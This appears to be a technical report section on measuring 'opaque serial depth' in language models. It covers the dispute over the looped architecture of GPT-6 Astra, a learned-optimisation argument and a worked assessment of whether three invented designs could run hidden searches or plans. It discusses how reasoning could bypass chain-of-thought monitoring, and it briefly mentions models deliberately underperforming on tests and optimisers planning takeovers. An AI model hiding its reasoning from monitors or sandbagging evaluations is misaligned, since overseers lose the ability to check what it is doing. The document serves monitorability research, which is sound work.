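The Redwood version aims to give a developer an answer before training begins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from a given point in the computation, which requires a trained model. They also suggest asking what training optimised that point to do. Sheffield and colleagues turn this second idea into fixed conditions. A point counts as readable if it meets all of the following:

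- **Origin.** The model learned to produce these outputs by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- **No new symbols.** Virtually all possible outputs got their meaning from that training. This excludes continuous thoughts and chains of newly invented tokens.
- **No change of use.** Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as another kind of data, for example as a code for its internal vectors.
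- **No fine adjustment from later steps.** Training does not pass gradients, the signals that tell a network how to change each number slightly, back through these outputs.

The definition allows ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, even if it makes the chain of thought unintelligible. A model whose reasoning has turned into gibberish can therefore still have a low opaque depth. Sheffield and colleagues accept this consequence of using a measure that depends only on the design, the training method and the way the model will run. They advise developers to measure readability separately.

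They also replace the size condition, "polynomial in the number of parameters", with a cap of 10^26 gates, which they estimate is about a million times more than current frontier models need. The original condition has no meaning for a single network, because any finite circuit is smaller than some polynomial. A lookup table with one gate for every possible input would exceed the cap at 87 input bits. At 17 bits per token, a table within the cap could cover prompts of at most five tokens.

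A gate in this version may compute any function of two 32-bit values. Gemma 3 1B stores its internal values in 16 bits, so one wire can carry two of them, and one gate can multiply two values by fixed weights and add the results. Much of the normalisation can also run in parallel with other operations. These changes reduce the count for a layer from 169 steps to 73, and the bound for the whole model from 4,490 to 1,954. The model is the same, so a depth figure means little unless the reader knows which gates were allowed and how hard someone tried to shorten the circuit. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies with secret designs report their depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculated in the same way.

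For a standard transformer, their bound is roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17).

With 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, this gives 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880 serial steps. Doubling the number of tokens adds 80 steps, and doubling the number of layers doubles the total.

None of the open-weight chain-of-thought models that Sheffield and colleagues examined has a depth above 17,000. Depth in these models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token, so a model that uses ten times as many parameters per token tends to be about 1.8 times as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold per year and developers keep dividing it between model size and data as they have in the past, depth will grow by about 22% per year and double every three to four years. Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model were more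 than twice as deep as the deepest open one, but developers of closed models do not publish the details needed to check.

### OpenAI's statement about Astra

In September 2026, a public dispute arose over the depth of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future …*, reported that part of Astra runs the same layers repeatedly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible. Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki's announcement that the computation graph of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, has a depth "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

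This kind of statement is more informative than one about whether a model has loops. The online essay *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argues that 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 separate layers run once. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so the statement gives depth only relative to an unknown number. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were shallower than GPT-4. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors, an increase that would take at least three years of ordinary scaling.

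It is also unclear whether Pachocki meant the depth of one token's computation or of a whole answer. MBaert explains in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) that the two can differ greatly in a looped model. Normally each layer attends only to keys and values that the same layer stored. To save memory, a looped model may instead let early loops read what late loops stored for earlier tokens. Information can then pass from late loops back to early ones without going through text. If the model runs its block four times per token, an opaque path through 1,000 tokens can contain up to 4,000 runs of the block. An assessor therefore needs to know both how many loops there are and what each loop can read.

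### Where one answer ends

A cap on computation per answer limits a search only if the search has to finish within one answer. Many systems save notes, call other programs or use one answer as input for the next question, and each of these can join many answers into one longer computation.

Sheffield and colleagues treat everything deployed to solve a problem as one AI system, including the model's memories and any other models it communicates with. If the memories and the messages between models are all ordinary text, the opaque depth of the whole system is still that of one forward pass. If they are internal vectors, the longest chain of vectors determines the depth. Suppose Gemma 3 1B produces ten answers of 100 tokens each, each building on the one before.

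| Link between the answers | Longest hidden stretch | Serial steps in total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,490 | 449,000 for each answer |
| Text notes | 4,490 | 4,490,000 |
| One stored vector, which each answer reads and replaces | 44,900 | 4,490,000 |

The middle column assumes that each answer uses one pass to update the stored vector. All entries are upper bounds because they use the bound at maximum length for every pass.

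With text notes, the opaque depth is the same as for a single answer, but the serial computation can be ten times as long. Someone who reads the notes may be able to follow it. A designer who wants to prevent the system from planning at all has to limit the total serial computation, which a cap on each answer doesn't do. The user can also link answers, for instance by pasting one forecast into the next request.

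Tool calls also complicate the count. Sheffield and colleagues treat the computers that a model uses through tools as outside the AI system, so they don't count the steps a tool performs. This suits their purpose, which is to measure the model's own hidden reasoning. But a model with a small forward pass can send a chess position to Stockfish and get back the result of a deep search, so anyone who claims that a system contains no search has to account for what its tools can do as well.

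They also exclude training between tasks, although it passes information from a model's output back into its weights. If a model updates its own weights while working on an answer, they count those updates towards its depth, but they admit that this is debatable. If a company updated a model after every answer, the weights could in effect become an unreadable memory.

Many models exchanging internal vectors may also do far more hidden work than one model, even if the chain of vectors is no longer than in a single model that feeds its own vectors back. Opaque serial depth can miss this extra work, so Sheffield and colleagues suggest also tracking the total number of operations a system can perform without passing information through readable text. In its *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability*, Redwood Research asks companies to disclose whether their models store memories as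 internal vectors, communicate through them or share stored keys and values.

### Depth and useful reasoning

A bound on depth does not measure how much useful reasoning a model does. In Gemma 3 1B, normalisation accounts for 68 of the 169 steps in most layers, although it only rescales numbers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, is a more extreme case. Twice in each of its 61 layers, it repeatedly adjusts a table of 16 numbers, which takes about 100 steps and uses no trained weights. This adds about 12,200 steps in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard the resulting high figure as a flaw in their definition.

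Models with similar depth can also differ greatly in what they can do without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer without visible or hidden reasoning tokens. On questions that require up to ten lookups in a row, GPT-5.5 was right 63% of the time and Astra 100%. The time horizon, again the length of tasks that a model gets right half the time, was about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5 and probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The estimate for Astra is rough because the calculation includes ten imaginary tests with long tasks and assumes that Astra would always fail them. Without them, the estimate is 2.5 hours.

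Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Extra tokens add parallel work but almost no depth. In Greenblatt's earlier measurements, time horizons for mathematics without a chain of thought doubled every nine months, while depth takes three to four years to double. This also suggests that something other than depth drives most of the progress.

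One also cannot compare a depth bound directly with the length of a search. In the earlier planning example with 1,000 states, two actions and ten outcomes per action, one round takes six steps: one to multiply, four to add and one to choose the better action. Planning 1,000 rounds ahead therefore takes 6,000 steps, which is more than the bound of 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B and less than the 6,206 for Gemma 3 4B. The larger model may still be unable to make such a plan, since it would complete only 34 rounds if it carried out one per layer. The smaller model might be able to solve the problem with a different procedure that needs fewer steps. To rule out a search by depth, one also needs a proof that every circuit of the permitted size that solves the problem takes more steps than the model has, and no such proof exists for searches like this one.

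Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical minimum may be a poor guide to real networks and suggest considering only circuits that experts find natural. They present the measure as an estimate of a design's potential for hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call theirs an imperfect proxy but argue that its errors are small compared with the changes they most want to detect. Removing the DeepSeek adjustments changes that model's figure far less than adding 1,000 continuous thoughts would. Sheffield and colleagues also argue that a developer could easily justify leaving out such an operation by disclosing how little computation and how few trained weights it involves.

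They also recommend testing what models can do without a chain of thought, but do not think such tests can replace counting serial steps. The results depend on how the testers prompt or fine-tune the model, a model might deliberately underperform, and the tests come too late for a developer still deciding which design to train.

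## A full assessment of three designs

The claim under test is that limiting the computation behind each answer keeps a predictor from optimising internally. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines optimising and gives the main argument for the claim. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone does not show whether a system does this, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle even though only its designer did any searching.

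### Why a time limit might favour stored rules

Training can do the searching in advance and leave the model with rules of thumb. The 2019 paper compares this with search at run time in a toy model that measures search in bits, where each bit halves the set of options. Picking one of 1,000 hypotheses takes about 10 bits. Suppose a task has N kinds of case, each needing its own policy, and training has P bits to spend. A model that can do x bits of search per answer costs f(x) bits to build. Training spreads the rest over all kinds of case, so each gets

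(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Let P be 1,000, and suppose that 10 bits of run-time search take 400 bits to build. With 10 kinds of case, a model without search gets 100 bits per case, and a searching model gets 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 kinds, the model without search gets 10 bits per case, and the searching model gets more, 6 + 10 = 16. But if a cap on computation cuts the search to 3 bits and it still takes 400 bits to build, the searching model gets only 6 + 3 = 9 bits per case with 100 kinds, less than the 10 bits the other model gets from stored rules.

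The paper therefore predicts that a penalty on running time will discourage optimisers. It predicts that a penalty on program length will encourage them, because a general procedure for solving mazes is shorter than a list of turns for one long maze. It also conjectures that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit for a problem can be an optimiser, though it calls this speculative.

The online essay *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* explains that short programs can be dangerous because some are powerful optimisers that use vast amounts of computation. It adds that we still need to understand why the same problem would not arise when training favours fast programs. There is some reason to think it could. Finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function is a search, and for a large enough collection of such functions, a circuit that steps downhill is probably smaller than one that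 stores every answer.

A cap also differs from a penalty, which counts every extra step against the model. Under a cap of 48 layers, a model can use the 48th without being penalized.

Even if a time penalty makes optimisers rarer, it could make the remaining ones worse. Working out at run time what serves the training objective takes computation, so a fast optimiser may instead pursue a substitute that is easier to compute. The paper compares this to evolution, which produced humans who care directly about food and pain because that is far easier than working out how each act affects the spread of their genes. The paper also describes a model that behaves well only because it has not yet run long enough to find a harmful strategy. A designer who tests a model's safety under one cap on computation may therefore learn little about how it behaves under a higher one.

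### Scarce computation in Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes a related argument about its proposed predictor, Scientist AI. The predictor does most of its computation during training so that it can answer quickly. Its network never has enough computation to be fully accurate, so working out a long-term plan for a takeover would make its predictions less precise elsewhere. Training should therefore select against such planning. The paper says this threat needs more research.

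This argument fits awkwardly with other parts of the proposal. The predictor may take extra time on a question by generating explanations and proofs. According to the paper, more computing power should also make the predictor safer, because its answers then approach the single correct probability. But the more spare computation the network has, the less accuracy it loses by running a hidden plan. At high levels of computing power, the case for safety therefore has to rest on convergence to the correct probability rather than on a shortage of computation.

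Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of a dangerous predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss before training begins, and the second is the factor by which training could raise that share. Their safety argument is meant to cover harm from both an internal optimiser and ordinary approximation errors, and it does not rely on a compute limit.

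The claim about limited computation is most convincing when a search is long and serial, competes for layers with the model's main task, and has answers that training cannot store because every case is new. A search can avoid the limit if it happens during training, as with the chess network that learned Stockfish's evaluations, or if it tests many candidates in parallel. How much search a given limit allows is a quantitative question.

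### Three invented designs

None of these designs exists:

- **Design A** has 48 layers and answers in one pass, without generating any text first.
- **Design B** runs a block of 12 layers up to 32 times in one pass, which makes 384 layers. It also generates no text before answering.
- **Design C** is design A with a readable chain of thought of at most 10,000 tokens.

The assessment assumes the following for all three designs. Each vector has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits. The context holds at most 131,072 tokens, including any blank ones that a user adds. Attention is causally masked. The answer is a single token, such as the number of a hypothesis or the next junction on a route. Nothing carries over between answers, and the model has no tools. The weights are the best possible, so "fits" does not mean that a trained model would perform the search.

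The formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives 4 × 12 + 17 + 17 = 82 serial steps per layer at full context length. Design C makes 10,001 passes, one for each chain token and one for the answer.

| Design | Layers in sequence | Serial steps in total | Longest unreadable stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 3,936 | 3,936 |
| B | 384 | 31,488 | 31,488 |
| C | 480,048 | 39,363,936 | 3,936 |

### Scoring 1,000 hypotheses

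Suppose the prompt lists 1,000 hypotheses of 100 tokens each, and scoring one takes ten layers. The model scores them all in parallel, then compares them in pairs, keeping the better of each pair. Each round of comparisons takes one layer, and ten rounds are enough to find the best hypothesis, so the total is 20 layers.

All three designs can score and compare hypotheses. Design A could use a scoring rule of up to 38 layers, and design B one of up to 374. Design C could also spend ten chain tokens on each hypothesis, which gives 480 layers per hypothesis. By the 2019 definition, this counts as optimising if the model represents the scoring criterion internally. Comparing hypotheses is much of what a useful predictor has to do, so a designer is unlikely to want a limit that prevents it.

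### Finding a route among 1,000 junctions

Suppose the map has 5,000 one-way streets and the prompt uses three tokens for each. At 38 layers, the looped construction described earlier is shallow enough for design A, but it needs a billion blank tokens, more than 7,000 times the limit.

A more compact method does the repeated squaring inside the vectors. Each junction gets a blank position, and 1,000 of the numbers in that position's vector record which junctions it can reach. In each round, every position combines the records of the junctions reachable so far from its own. Because of the causal mask, each round needs a new block of 1,000 blanks that reads from the previous block. The starting table and ten rounds take 11,000 blanks.

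If each round takes two layers, and reading the map and choosing the next junction take eight more, the total is 28 layers. This is a sketch, not a published theorem, and the layer counts are assumptions. More simply, Design C can write down each junction as it reaches it, using at most 1,000 tokens and no blanks.

### Satisfying constraints on 40 variables

Forty true-or-false variables have 2^40 possible assignments, about 1.1 trillion. If each position tests one assignment per layer, design A tests about 6 million and design B about 50 million, which is about one in 22,000 of the total. Neither design can therefore test every assignment.

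Another method needs far fewer tests if each constraint involves three variables. Uwe Schöning published it in 1999. It starts from a random assignment and, as long as some constraint is broken, changes one of that constraint's variables at random. Compare the current assignment with some fixed solution. At least one of the three variables in a broken constraint differs from the solution, so each change gets closer to it with probability at least 1/3. From j wrong values, the chance of ever reaching a solution is then at least 1/2^j. Each variable starts out right or wrong with equal probability, so one such walk succeeds with probability at least

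(1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2)^40 = (3/4)^40,

or about 1 in 100,000. Nearly all successful walks need no more than 120 changes.

A model can run one walk at each blank position, with the random choices fixed in advance. Attention can find a broken constraint because the product of a query and a key can count how many of the constraint's conditions fail. If each change takes two layers, 120 changes take 240 layers, which fit within Design B's 384. After a prompt of 1,000 tokens, Design B has room for about 130,000 walks. If a solution exists, Design B finds one about 73% of the time. Design A can make only 24 changes per walk, so its chance is lower.

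Design C can search by trial and error in text, writing one token each time it assigns a value to a variable or undoes an assignment. The cap allows 10,000 such changes, which is enough when the constraints soon determine most of the values, but hard instances may need more.

### Carrying out 200 planning steps

In this example, the model plans 200 steps ahead in a Markov decision process with 20 states, using the round-by-round method described earlier. We assume that one layer can complete one round. One attention head for each action averages over the possible next states, and the feed-forward block picks the best action.

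Design B finishes 200 rounds in 17 loops. It needs 4,000 blanks because each round needs its own block of 20. Design C can write one token for each value, which takes 4,000 tokens. Design A completes only 48 of the 200 rounds.

That verdict on design A depends entirely on the assumption of one round per layer. At six serial steps per round, as in the earlier planning example, 200 rounds take 1,200 serial steps, and design A has 3,936. If a layer could complete five rounds, design A could finish all 200. An approximate plan may also be enough to do harm. With a discount factor of 0.9, such a plan takes 44 rounds, which design A can complete even at one round per layer.

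With 1,000 states, the same procedures need 200,000 blanks in design B and 200,000 tokens in design C, so neither fits.

### The twelve verdicts

In the table, "high" certainty means the procedure would still fit if it took twice as many layers or chain tokens. "Medium" means it fits without that margin. "Low" means the verdict depends on which procedures the assessor has considered.

| Task | Design | Serial steps needed | Width needed | Verdict | Certainty |
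|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hypotheses | A | 20 layers | 100,000 positions | Fits | High |
| | B | 20 layers | 100,000 positions | Fits | High |
| | C | 20 layers, no chain | 100,000 positions | Fits | High |
| Route, 1,000 junctions | A | 28 layers | 26,000 positions | Fits | Medium |
| | B | 28 layers | 26,000 positions | Fits | High |
| | C | Up to 1,000 passes | 16,000 positions | Fits | High |
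| Constraints, 40 variables | A | 240 layers | 131,000 positions | Does not fit in full | Low |
| | B | 240 layers | 131,000 positions | Fits, with 73% success | Medium |
| | C | One pass per change | Up to 11,000 positions | Depends on the instance | Low |
| 200 planning steps, 20 states | A | 200 layers | 4,000 blanks | Does not fit | Low |
| | B | 200 layers | 4,000 blanks | Fits | Medium |
| | C | 4,000 passes | 4,000 chain tokens | Fits | High |

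Both cells marked as not fitting have low certainty, because no known theorem excludes every other procedure for a model of this size.

### Four errors in such assessments

Finding routes is NL-complete and one pass stays within TC0, but this does not show that design A cannot find routes among 1,000 junctions, even if the two classes differ. The theorem is about maps of every size and does not set a limit on one fixed model. One sign of this is that the argument does not depend on design A having 48 layers and would be the same for a model with 4,800.

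Ignoring width leads to the opposite mistake. The route method with a billion blanks looks feasible for design A if one counts only its 38 layers. To catch this mistake, one can ask where the model stores each intermediate result, then count the positions and the numbers in each vector.

Some assessments count only visible tokens. Designs A and B both write nothing before they answer, so their token counts are the same, although design B runs eight times as many layers. A quick check is to redo the assessment on paper with the loop limit raised from 32 to 320. If the reported amount of computation stays the same, the assessment has left out the loops.

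The fourth error is to overlook state that passes from one answer to the next. Design A completes only 48 planning rounds per answer, but a user can then ask for each of the 20 values at that point, one per answer, and paste them into the next prompt. Four such stages of 20 answers each, plus one final answer, complete the 200 rounds in 81 answers. If the system stored the values internally, five answers would be enough. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* expects saved state to favour optimisers because it gives them more time to finish.

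*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* requires every query to start from a fresh instance, so that identical queries get identical results. One can test this by switching off random sampling and putting the same question to a new session and to one that has already answered others. Different answers suggest that the system has kept something from earlier queries, though identical answers do not prove that it has kept nothing. The test also misses information carried between queries by users, surrounding programs or later training. In the design of Bengio and colleagues, for example, a program around the predictor can call it many times, and observations made after deployment may enter the data for a later training run.

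### A checklist

1. Which search does the limit have to prevent, on inputs of what size, and how often would the search have to succeed to matter?
2. How many layers can run in sequence before the answer, counting every loop and every generated token?
3. How many positions and numbers per position are available, including blank tokens that a user could add?
4. Does any known procedure, including a parallel, random or approximate one, fit within both limits?
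5. If none fits, does the exclusion rest on a theorem with numbers for this model, on a conjecture about growing inputs, or only on the procedures someone has tried?
6. Could training have stored the results of the search or a shortcut to them?
7. What can pass from one answer to the next through text, stored vectors, weights, tools or users?
8. Has anyone tried to train this model to do the search, and tested it while varying only the number of dependent steps?
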